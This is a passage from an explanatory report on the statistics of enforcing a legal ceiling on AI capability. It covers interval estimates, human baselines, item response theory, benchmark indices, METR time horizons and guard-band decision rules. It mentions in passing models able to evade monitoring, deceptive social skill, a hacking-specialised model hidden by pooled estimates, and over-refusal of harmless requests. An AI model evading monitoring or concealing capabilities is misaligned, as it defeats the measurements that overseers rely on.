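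A capability ceiling like the invented one needs generalized accuracy, because it applies to the model's true success rate rather than its score on the 100 tasks in the test. Benchmark accuracy would be easier to measure, as with the fixed list of questions discussed earlier, but the verdict would depend on which 100 tasks an official had picked. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it has to cover the model's ability beyond those tasks.

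Even generalized accuracy covers only tasks of the same kind as those in the test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, explains that adding questions narrows the interval around a system's estimated performance on such tasks, but provides no evidence that the score reflects a broader ability, such as reasoning, that would carry over to other formats and to real use. A department could therefore measure a system's success rate on multiple-choice questions to within one percentage point and still have little idea whether the system matches "human cognitive performance".

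### Getting more from the same results

When more tasks are unaffordable, an evaluator can often narrow the interval by making assumptions about how results relate to each other. Keller and colleagues collected results from 22 models on three benchmarks and analyzed them with generalized linear mixed models. In the simplest model of this type, the chance p that system i solves question j depends on the system's ability, a, and the question's difficulty, d:

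log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aᵢ − dⱼ

The analyst assumes that the test items' difficulties follow a bell curve, estimates its spread from the data and calculates the system's average success rate over the whole curve. In Keller and colleagues' tests, this method gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals.

The narrower interval is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. If a test contains one group of easy questions and another that is nearly impossible, a single bell curve describes it badly, and the interval may miss the true rate more often than it should. NIST notes that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data. With only 100 tasks, though, such a check would probably detect only large departures. Human judgment of difficulty may not help much either, since the difficulty labels from GPQA-Diamond's question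 writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. Fitting all systems together also creates a legal oddity, because one developer's estimated success rate would depend partly on how its competitors' models performed.

Luettgau and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, extend this approach to tests with several levels. Their HiBayES software groups repeated attempts by task, tasks by subdomain and subdomains by domain, and estimates all the levels together. It pulls each group's estimate toward the average of the others, most strongly when the group has few results. This technique, called partial pooling, makes estimates more stable when evaluators have fewer than 20 results per group.

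In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. Averaging over all the items gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to span both. If a law set a 70% ceiling on overall performance, the simple average would be above it and the hierarchical estimate below it. The two estimates differ because they weight the domains differently. Statistical methods can't be used to determine how much weight each domain deserves, so the legislature would have to decide.

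Partial pooling could also underestimate a model's ability in one dangerous domain. If a model solved 12 of 20 tasks in each of four domains and 19 of 20 in computer hacking, the method would lower the hacking estimate by treating part of that score as luck. That is reasonable if the domains resemble each other, but a mistake if the developer trained the model specifically to hack. A department that used the method for a ceiling on hacking would have to justify treating the other four domains as relevant.

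Bayesian models of this kind also require prior distributions, which describe what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the results. Priors hardly affect the estimate when a test has thousands of items, but they can change it noticeably when it has only 20. Luettgau and colleagues argue that stating priors explicitly at least lets other researchers criticize them. That defense works better in a scientific journal than in an enforcement case, where an official could try several priors and keep the one that puts the model on the preferred side of the ceiling. The department could prevent this by publishing its priors before the test.

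### When people set the line

The invented ceiling is a fixed number. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act instead compares systems with human performance, and a department would have to estimate that by testing a sample of people. The line would then have a standard error of its own. If the tests of the model and the people are independent, the gap between their scores has a standard error of

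SE(gap) = √(SE(model)² + s²/h)

where h is the number of people and s is the standard deviation of their scores.

For example, suppose the ceiling is the average score of licensed professionals. The department tests 25 of them, each on a fresh random set of tasks, and they average 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of their average is 10/√25, or 2 points. The model's score of 84% has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the standard error of the 4-point gap is √(3.7² + 2²), or about 4.2 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −4 to +12 points.

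Testing the model on more tasks would reduce only the model's part of the error. Even if the department knew the model's true rate exactly, the gap between the model and the professionals would be uncertain by about 4 points in either direction. With five professionals instead of 25, the uncertainty would be about 12 points, partly because it is hard to estimate the spread of scores from only five. If the people and the model attempt the same tasks, the errors partly cancel, as they do when two models take the same test. The evaluator should then compare the results task by task.

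Published human baselines are often about this small. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) compared models with five people on 37 questions from a detective game. It estimated that GPT-5 performed at the 98th percentile of human players (95% interval: 86th to 100th) and the older GPT-4.1 at the 53rd (0 to 91st). If the legal ceiling were the median player, this test could not show whether GPT-4.1 was above or below it. Most of the uncertainty came from the small numbers of people and questions, and less from variation between the models' runs. GPT-5's percentile is also extrapolated from an assumed bell curve, since the best of the five players was only at an estimated 88th.

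*HUME* (2025), which compared people and models on text-processing tasks, gave people between 20 and 50 items per task. People scored 45.8% at classifying texts by emotion, with a Wilson interval from 32.6% to 59.7%. The best model scored 75.4%, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the gap may still be weak evidence of superhuman ability, because people agreed with each other so little about the emotions that the model may simply have learned the quirks of the official labels.

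### Choosing the people

The ceiling also depends on which people the department tests. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with 48 people at reverse engineering, which means working out how software functions without its source code. On one of two programs, three leading commercial models averaged 5.2 points out of 7. The top ten people averaged 6.7, the middle 28 averaged 4.2 and the bottom ten averaged 1.7. The models would exceed a ceiling set at the middle group's average but not one set at the top group's.

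Doria and colleagues used the top ten people as their reference and added the variance of those people's scores to the variance of the models' runs, as in the formula above. They then tested whether the data could rule out that the models were more than one point worse than the reference. For this program the data could not, because the lower limit for the gap was −2.21 points. For the other program the limit was −0.92, so the data narrowly ruled it out. The reference is probably a little high, because the top ten were chosen by score and speed on the same program and some of them were presumably lucky that day.

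A ceiling set at the level of the best human would be even harder to measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with human cognition, notes that the uncertainty around the highest score in a sample is difficult to quantify. The highest score also tends to rise as more people take the test. A random sample of 25 people has a 22% chance of including anyone from the top 1% of the population, and a sample of 100 has a 63% chance. A department could therefore raise the ceiling just by recruiting more people. Burnell and colleagues propose ranking each system by the percentage of people it outperforms in a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample would suit a ceiling based on ordinary adults but would include too few specialists to set a ceiling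 based on them.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that researchers usually test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. They propose using the world's population as the reference group. Since nobody can test a sample of that population on every question, they use a language model to adjust existing results for differences in age, education, language and other factors. The adjustment worked fairly well when they used a subgroup's results to predict those of the full sample, but predicting the world's results requires much more extrapolation. A regulator who adopted the method would be relying on one AI system to set the legal limit for others.

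Whether a model exceeds a human ceiling also depends on how people's results are combined. For Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about 40 strong mathematics students and subject experts formed eight teams and had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have since overtaken, beat the average team but scored lower than the teams combined, where a problem counted as solved if any team solved it. The same result would put o4-mini above a ceiling based on the average team and below one based on the combined score.

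Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should describe how they recruited people and report important differences between the human and AI tests. One such difference is whether the people could use AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build and improve agents, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four working hours and could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8. If a department measured human performance that way, the legal ceiling would rise whenever a better assistant came out.

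## Placing systems on a common ability scale

A success rate depends on the difficulty of the test as well as on the system. If one model solves 70% of an easy test and another solves 50% of a hard one, the percentages alone don't show which model is more capable. A department that replaced its test with a harder one would also need a new ceiling, since scoring 80% would now take more ability. *Item response theory* (IRT), which researchers first developed for human exams, estimates the difficulty of every item and the ability of every test-taker together and puts both on one scale. A system's *ability parameter* is its position on that scale, and a legislature could define the ceiling as a position on the same scale.

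### Difficulty and discrimination

The mixed model in the previous section gave each question a difficulty. The two-parameter logistic model, a standard form of IRT, adds a second property called discrimination. Under this model, the chance that a system passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. If ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a system passes it half the time.

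Discrimination measures how sharply the chance of passing an item rises with ability near the item's difficulty. If an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, a system with an ability of 0 passes it 27% of the time and a system with an ability of 2 passes it 73% of the time. If the discrimination is 2, those rates become 12% and 88%, so the item separates the two systems much better. If the discrimination is zero, every system has a 50% chance of passing.

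Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so the software estimates both from a table of which system passed which item. It looks for the values that make those results most probable. An item that only strong systems pass must be hard, and a system that passes hard items must be strong, so each set of estimates depends on the other. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, first estimated the items' properties, assuming that the systems' abilities follow a bell curve, and then found the most probable ability for each system. The systems don't all have to take the same items, as long as they share enough for the software to link the results.

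The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every probability the same, so the analyst has to fix a reference point. A statute that set the ceiling at "an ability of 1.4" would mean nothing unless it also named the items that anchor the scale.

### Where a test is precise

How precisely a test measures ability depends on the *Fisher information* of its items, which is how much each result narrows down the system's ability. For a single item it is

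I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

The information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total:

SE(θ) = 1 / √(I₁(θ) + I₂(θ) + … + Iₙ(θ))

P × (1 − P) is largest when P is 50%. If a system is almost certain to pass an item, an evaluator learns little from seeing it pass. The table shows the effect for 100 items of equal difficulty, each with a discrimination of 1.

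| System's chance of passing each item | Ability minus difficulty | Total information | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 25 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4.75 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The ability estimate for a system that passes 5% of the items has a standard error of 0.46, the same as for a system that passes 95%, because a test that is too hard is as uninformative as one that is too easy. To reduce the standard error to 0.20 for the system that passes 95%, the evaluator would need about 526 items of the same difficulty.

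This is consistent with the earlier formula for the standard error of a score, even though that formula gives 5 percentage points at a score of 50% and only 2.2 points at 95%. Near the top of a test, a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in score. Going from 95% to 97% takes 0.53 units of ability, compared with 0.08 for going from 50% to 52%.

If a model passes every item, the results set no upper limit on its ability, and the estimate depends on the analyst's prior. Suppose a model passes 100 items with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. If the prior is a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable ability is about 3.4, which would be below a legal ceiling of 4. With a standard deviation of 2, it is about 4.5, which would be above that ceiling.

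The invented model shows how choosing better tasks can reduce the number needed. Suppose that every task in the statutory population has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The 80% ceiling then corresponds to an ability of 1.39, and a score of 84% gives an estimated ability of 1.66 with a standard error of 0.27. The model is still about one standard error above the ceiling, because converting the results to a new scale adds no evidence. If the evaluator instead uses tasks with a difficulty of 1.39, a system exactly at the ceiling would pass half of them, and a model with an ability of 1.66 would pass about 57%. About 210 of these tasks would be enough to rule out an ability at the ceiling, compared with about 385 of the original ones. If the tasks also had a discrimination of 2, about 55 would be enough.

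A department that wants to enforce a ceiling needs tasks whose difficulty is close to the ceiling. Adaptive tests go further and match each new task to the current estimate of the system's ability. But using harder tasks creates a legal problem because they don't belong to the population that the statute defined. The evaluator would be inferring a success rate on one kind of task from results on another, and the developer could dispute the curve that connects them.

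### Thousands of items and few test-takers

AI evaluators usually have many items but few systems to calibrate them on, whereas exam boards can calibrate their questions on thousands of people. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 192 language models and 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks, a large sample for the field. Those benchmarks measure behavior, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, but calibrating a capability test requires estimating the same item properties.

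Discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark, so a simpler model that treats all items as equally informative fitted badly. Discrimination was also hard to estimate. If every stronger system passes an item and every weaker one fails it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. With few systems, this can easily happen by chance.

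Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem by splitting the models into two random halves. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and re-estimated their discrimination in the other. Averaged over ten splits, the items kept 28% of their discrimination on the benchmark AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors that pull extreme values toward typical ones (regularization) raised these averages to 68% and 76%.

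These errors would make a test look more precise than it is, because information depends on the square of discrimination. If the real discrimination is 28% of the estimate, the calculated standard error for a system near the items' difficulty is about 3.6 times too small. Even at 68%, it is about 1.5 times too small. A department that searched a large pool for the most discriminating items near its ceiling would have this problem. It could reduce the problem by re-estimating those items on systems not used to choose them, if enough such systems existed.

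### Many benchmarks on one scale

Evaluators often publish only a system's overall score on a benchmark, without its result on each question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore treated each benchmark as if it were a single item:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as before, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that corresponds to discrimination. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs, but they overlap enough to link models that were never tested on the same benchmark. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

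On this scale GPT-4 scored 1.60, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while the best score was rising by about 0.55 units a year. A ceiling anywhere in that group would have separated models whose developers were only a few months apart. The paper's error bars show how far a model's estimated capability can move before the overall fit becomes 5% worse. This is a useful check on the estimate, but the error bars would not have helped much in court because they have no stated probability of containing the true value.

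The newest benchmarks were the hardest to place. Few models did well on them, so most scores lay on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of these tests. This is a problem for enforcing a law against superintelligence, because the department needs items near the ceiling. If the ceiling is far above every existing system, all the systems will fail those items, and the results will hardly show whether an item is slightly too hard for the best model or far too hard. The department could calibrate such items on human experts, provided that the items that are hard for people are also hard for AI.

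Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies the same approach to regularly updated data and rescales the numbers to make them easier to read. In 2026 Epoch moved to a Bayesian version, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The change also led to a new dispute about perfect scores. In a November post, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) says the index depends on how the analyst handles them.

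Clipping means replacing a score of 100% with one slightly below it. Some statistical models require this because they use the logarithm of the odds of success, which is infinite at 100%. The choice of replacement strongly affects the log-odds, which are 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, lowered perfect scores by 0.1 percentage points on a similar scale and found that halving the adjustment hardly changed the estimated fall in AI prices. The choice could matter more for a prohibition, because a price trend averages over hundreds of models, while a prohibition concerns a single model that is likely to have several perfect scores.

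Zhu built the scale to compare the prices of equally capable models. It covers 782 models and 64 benchmarks, and includes a standard error for each model's ability. The median standard error was 0.187 in the weakest fifth of models and 0.084 in the strongest fifth. Zhu had expected it to be largest for the strongest models, because they get nearly everything right on older tests.

Ability estimates are more precise for leading models because laboratories and leaderboards test them on more benchmarks, which adds information even if some of the tests are too easy. The standard errors closely followed one over the square root of each model's information, as the formula predicts. A department could not count on the same precision for an unreleased model, which might already be illegal under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. No leaderboard would have tested it, so the department would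 have to run a wide range of benchmarks itself. The least precise ability estimate in Zhu's data had a standard error of 3.3.

### A model that outgrew its test

METR measures ability in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a logistic curve for each AI agent, relating its chance of success on a task to the time a human expert takes. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. This resembles IRT, except that task difficulty comes from human working times instead of other systems' results.

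METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page on 8 May 2026, together with a warning: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Reports put the interval for this model at 8.5 to 55 hours, so its upper end is more than six times its lower end. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company quotes METR as putting the model at "at least" 16 hours and at the upper end of what it can measure without new tasks. (Anthropic describes this as how long the model "could work", but METR stresses that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks and not how long an agent can run.)

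IRT predicts a wide interval like this one for a model that is too strong for its test. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, evaluators have to extend the curve past them to find where it would cross 50%, and curves that fit the results about equally well cross at very different points. From the reported interval, a department could not tell whether the model exceeded a 24-hour ceiling, but it could tell that the model exceeded a four-hour ceiling, because the whole interval lies above four hours. A test that is far too easy to measure a system's ability can therefore still show that the system exceeds a low ceiling.

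In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR (2026) reports that this significantly tightened its intervals for recent models. But longer tasks cost more to add. An evaluator who hired two experts to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would pay for at least 3,200 hours of skilled work.

METR does not report a time horizon at 99% reliability because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Faulty tasks would also distort the result much more, since a single broken one can make a system that succeeds 99% of the time look noticeably worse. A legislature that set its ceiling at near-perfect performance would face the same measurement problems.

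### Limits on loss and limits on ability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something close to a voluntary capability ceiling. Laboratories would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training.

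Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report on the post, summarizes them. Loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it learns to solve problems and complete tasks. Developers can change the measured loss by organizing training or formatting the evaluation differently. A limit on loss could also push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

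Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index to show what loss misses. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version uses IRT as Ho and colleagues did and combines public benchmarks with internal ones. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. The table gives oaoage's figures for four OpenAI models.

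| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that prohibited any model with a loss below 0.89 would ban GPT-4.5 and allow o3, although o3 is 12 points higher on the index. Ho and colleagues' scale also ranks o3 higher, at 2.51 compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. Loss figures also can't be used directly to set a common limit, because each company measures loss on its own code. Outsiders can compare how fast the companies' loss curves fall, but not the loss values themselves.

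The case for using this index as a legal limit is weak. The index values come without margins of error, so a reader can't tell whether the three-point difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet is more than noise. Some of the benchmarks are internal, so a regulator couldn't reproduce the numbers without Anthropic's help. Anthropic also doesn't propose to rely on the index alone. It plans to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

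### One number for many abilities

Anthropic's separate measures reflect a common objection to capability indices, that no single number can describe what a system can do. Ho and colleagues accept that this is literally true. On SWE-bench Verified, the software test described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham in which it took two numbers to explain most of the variation in scores. One was close to general capability. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

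Zhu fitted a separate IRT model to the individual questions in each of five benchmarks. The resulting ability estimates usually ranked models similarly to the overall scale, with a median rank correlation of 0.73. Chess puzzles were a sharper exception, with a correlation of only 0.10, so a model's general ability barely predicted how well it solved them. Safety benchmarks fit a single scale even less well. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, one factor explained 47% of the variation between models and three explained 77%, partly because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

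Ho and colleagues say they chose a single scale for simplicity, and they argue that it predicts well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation in results. It also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which come from a different method.

That is good support for using an index to enforce a ceiling on general ability, such as human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, but much weaker support for using one to enforce a ceiling on a particular ability. Like partial pooling, a single index can hide the hacking ability of a model trained mainly to hack. To detect it, a department would need a separate scale for hacking, with its own difficult items. Each scale would then have fewer items and a larger standard error than one that pooled everything.

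### The same score and a different verdict

IRT can also assign different abilities to two models that pass the same number of items. Suppose a test has 50 sharp items with a discrimination of 2 and 50 blunt ones with a discrimination of 0.5, all with a difficulty of 0. A system with an 80% success rate on this mixture has an ability of about 1.35, so the law sets the ceiling there. Two models each solve 84 of the 100 items:

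| | Sharp items solved | Blunt items solved | Estimated ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48 of 50 | 36 of 50 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Model B | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 1.21 | 0.24 |

Model A's estimate is above the ceiling and Model B's is below it. This form of IRT weights each pass by the item's discrimination, so a sharp item counts four times as much as a blunt one. Neither estimate is far enough from 1.35 to establish which side of the ceiling the model is on, but an official who looked only at the estimates would ban Model A and clear Model B. Model A's developer would object that a simple count treats the two models alike.

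Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, found a similar effect in real results. They tested seven small open models on eight kinds of task. One model had the same accuracy on two kinds, but its estimated ability was lower on one of them because the questions were easier. A simple average and an ability parameter measure different things, and Jo and Wilson don't conclude that either is wrong. They think an evaluator should state what "capability" means and choose between the two on that basis.

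Two other methods divide capability into separate skills. When applied to the same answers, one gave the models much higher scores for social reasoning than the other. The models had done badly at recommending films, and the method with the lower scores could attribute this only to poor social reasoning. The other could attribute it to a lack of knowledge about the world. If a law prohibited systems with a certain level of social skill, perhaps because such skill makes deception easier, the choice of method could determine whether a system was prohibited.

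Jo and Wilson raise another problem that affects the standard error. IRT assumes that once a system's ability is known, its results on different items are independent. But rewording a question can shift an AI system's performance systematically, and a benchmark's writers tend to phrase all its questions in a similar style. If that style suits one model, its errors will run in the same direction across the test. The information formula will overstate the precision, as the simple formula for a score does when tasks come in related groups.

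Whether a system is above a fixed ceiling is a question about its level, and Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings does not justify claims about levels. Jo and Wilson found that simple averages and IRT mostly ranked the models alike, so a defender of IRT can argue that the choice of method usually makes little difference to the order of the systems. But the distances between systems can change even when their order barely does. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchored Zhu's scale showed signs that some models might have seen the questions in training. Removing those six left the ranking of 496 models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but it changed the distances between models enough to roughly halve the estimated effect of capability on price in two of Zhu's three analyses.

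A legislature could rely more on the stable rankings by naming a reference system and prohibiting anything more capable. The department would then only have to establish which of two systems ranks higher, and it could test both on the same items. This approach would work better for a pause at roughly today's level of AI than for a ban on superintelligence, because no superintelligent system exists to serve as the reference.

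Even rankings depend on which benchmarks the index includes. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty gives it about twice the weight in Ho and colleagues' method, even though the systems' answers haven't changed. Using results on individual questions would avoid this, but for many benchmarks those results aren't published. A department could at least fix the benchmarks, anchors, priors and treatment of perfect scores before testing any system. Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators publish such choices on an "Evaluation Card" and repeat the analysis under other plausible theories of capability. The department would still need to know which measure is legally binding if the simple average put a system above the ceiling and the ability parameter put it below.

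## Rules that turn an uncertain score into a finding

A score of 84 becomes a legal finding only when someone applies a *decision rule*, which sets in advance the finding that each test result leads to. "A model that solves more than 80 tasks is prohibited" and "a model is prohibited unless it solves fewer than 73" are both decision rules for enforcing the invented 80% ceiling. They differ in what the department assumes about a model before it sees any results, and in how much evidence it needs to abandon that assumption.

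### Starting from "below" or from "above"

Statisticians call the starting assumption the *null hypothesis*. A tester keeps it unless the results would be very improbable if it were true, which researchers usually define as a chance of 5% or less.

Suppose the department has to start by assuming that the invented model is lawful, with a true success rate of 80% or less. Among lawful models, one at exactly 80% has the best chance of a high score by luck, so the department does its calculation for that one. Its chance of solving at least c of n tasks is

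P(X ≥ c) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(n − k), summed over k from c to n

On 100 tasks, a model right at the ceiling has a 19% chance of scoring 84 or more, an 8.0% chance of scoring 86 or more and a 4.7% chance of scoring 87 or more. The department therefore needs a score of at least 87 to prove a violation.

If the law assumes that the model is above the ceiling, the developer must disprove it with a score so low that a model above the ceiling would rarely get it. A model just above the 80% ceiling has a 3.4% chance of solving 72 tasks or fewer and a 5.6% chance of solving 73 or fewer, so the developer needs a score of 72 or lower.

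Neither side can prove its case with a score from 73 to 86, so the starting assumption decides the outcome. The table gives the limits for three test sizes.

| Tasks in the test | Proves the model is above 80% | Proves it is not | Proves neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 solved | 12 or fewer | 13 to 19 (65% to 95%) |
| 100 | 87 or more | 72 or fewer | 73 to 86 |
| 1,000 | 822 or more | 778 or fewer | 779 to 821 (77.9% to 82.1%) |

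The department could prove a violation with a 20-task test only if the model made no mistakes. With 1,000 tasks, a score of 84% would be enough, because a model at the ceiling would score that high less than once in a thousand tests.

People often misread a result in the unresolved zone. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a paper on detecting prohibited uses of AI in academic publishing, warns that failing to reject the null hypothesis does not prove compliance. If the department initially presumed the model lawful and the model scored 84, the department could report that it had not shown a violation, but certifying the model as compliant would require a score of 72 or less.

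### Guard bands

Inspectors of manufactured goods have the same difficulty when a part measures very close to its permitted limit. The main guide to the subject is JCGM 106, written by a joint committee of international measurement bodies and reissued by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It describes three decision rules.

Under *simple acceptance*, the inspector compares the measured value directly with the limit. Under *guarded acceptance*, the inspector accepts an item only if the measured value is inside the limit by some margin, called a *guard band*. Under *guarded rejection*, the inspector rejects an item only if the measured value is outside the limit by such a margin. According to OIML, people often use guarded rejection when they want clear evidence of a violation before they act, as with speeding tickets.

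The table applies the three rules to the invented ceiling and a test of 100 tasks, with the limits from the exact calculation above.

| Rule | Scores that lead to a ban | Verdict on a score of 84 | Chance of banning a model at exactly 80% | Chance of missing a model at 84% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 81 or more | Banned | 46% | 17% |
| Guarded rejection | 87 or more | Allowed | 4.7% | 75% |
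| Guarded acceptance | 73 or more | Banned | 97% | 0.2% |

The last two columns show the two kinds of mistake. Metrologists call the chance of accepting a bad item the *consumer's risk* and the chance of rejecting a good one the *producer's risk*, after the people each mistake usually harms. For a capability ceiling, these are the risks of a false negative and a false positive, respectively. (JCGM 106 uses "false positive" the other way round, for a wrongly accepted item.) With a given test, moving the limit to reduce one risk always increases the other.

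The guard band has a simple formula:

w = r × U, where U = 2u

Here u is the standard uncertainty, which corresponds to the standard error, and r is a multiplier that depends on how much risk is acceptable. For a model at the ceiling and a test of 100 tasks, u is 4 percentage points, so U is 8 points.

The international standard for machined parts, ISO 14253-1, sets a default guard band of 1.65u, or 6.6 points here, according to its text as reproduced unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023). That puts the limits at 86.6 and 73.4, almost the same as in the exact calculation. Before 2017 the default was 2u, which would have required a score of 88 to prove a violation.

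These multipliers assume that measurements follow a bell curve, and they fail for very strict rules on small tests. ILAC, the world association of laboratory accreditors, lists a multiplier of 3 for an error risk below one in a million in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019). On 100 tasks, this multiplier would require a score of 104, while the exact binomial calculation gives 97.

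The 95% in the ISO standard also means something slightly different from the 5% in a hypothesis test. The standard requires a 95% probability that the true value is beyond the limit, given the measurement and no prior knowledge, whereas a hypothesis test measures how probable the score would be if the true value were at the limit. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, a score of 84 out of 100 gives an 82% probability that the model is above the ceiling. This is well short of 95%, so a score of 84 does not prove a violation under either method.

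### When neither side can prove its case

Under ISO 14253-1, uncertainty counts against whoever is trying to prove something. A supplier who wants to show that a part is good must allow for measurement error, and so must a customer who wants to show that it is bad. The standard points out that this can cause a problem for resellers, who act as both customer and supplier. If a part measures too close to the limit, the reseller can neither return it as faulty nor prove to a buyer that it is sound.

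An AI developer could be in a similar position under a law like the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which provides for both approvals and prosecutions. Suppose the developer had to prove compliance to get approval, and the government had to prove a violation to get a conviction. A model that scored 84 would be refused approval, and a prosecution based on that score would fail. The two outcomes are consistent because neither side could prove what it had to.

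The rule also affects who wants a better test. ISO 14253-1 notes that reducing uncertainty benefits the party with the burden of proof. A developer with a model at 70% would pay for 1,000 tasks if it had to prove compliance, because with 100 tasks it would succeed only about 70% of the time. If the government had to prove a violation, a developer with a model at 84% would be better off with a department that could afford only 100 tasks.

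A department can use more than two verdicts. ILAC describes four: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. With a guard band of 8 points, the invented model would get a conditional fail, because its score is above the ceiling by less than the guard band. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. In its example, the system passes if the required score is 0.75, because the whole interval is above that score. If the required score is 0.80, which falls inside the interval, the decision goes to a higher level of review.

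These schemes postpone the hard decision, since a court can't convict someone conditionally and the law still has to provide for a model that remains in the middle category. The standards bodies offer little help. BSI's *statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* expressly excludes from its scope what to do after an inconclusive result.

A law could also use simple acceptance but bar decisions based on imprecise measurements. OIML gives the example of inspectors who judge measuring instruments without a guard band, provided that the expanded uncertainty (U) is no more than a third of the permitted error. A capability law could require U to be at most 2 points, which would take 1,600 tasks for a model near the ceiling. The department would then be wrong about half the time for models almost exactly at 80%, but seldom for models more than 2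 points away.

ILAC expects laboratories and their customers to agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with another. Agreeing in advance matters more for a ban than for a machine part. An official who chose the guard band after seeing a score of 84 would in effect be choosing whether the system passes.

AI developers already use margins that resemble guard bands, but these allow for growth in capability between evaluations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes safety buffers that trigger action while a model is still some way below a dangerous capability level. Developers measure these buffers in months or in "effective compute". A department that also wanted to allow for measurement error would need a wider margin.

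### How often a test catches a prohibited model

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a system that is above the ceiling. With 100 tasks and a limit of 87, the power against a model with a true rate of 84% is 25%, so the department would fail to prove a real violation three times out of four.

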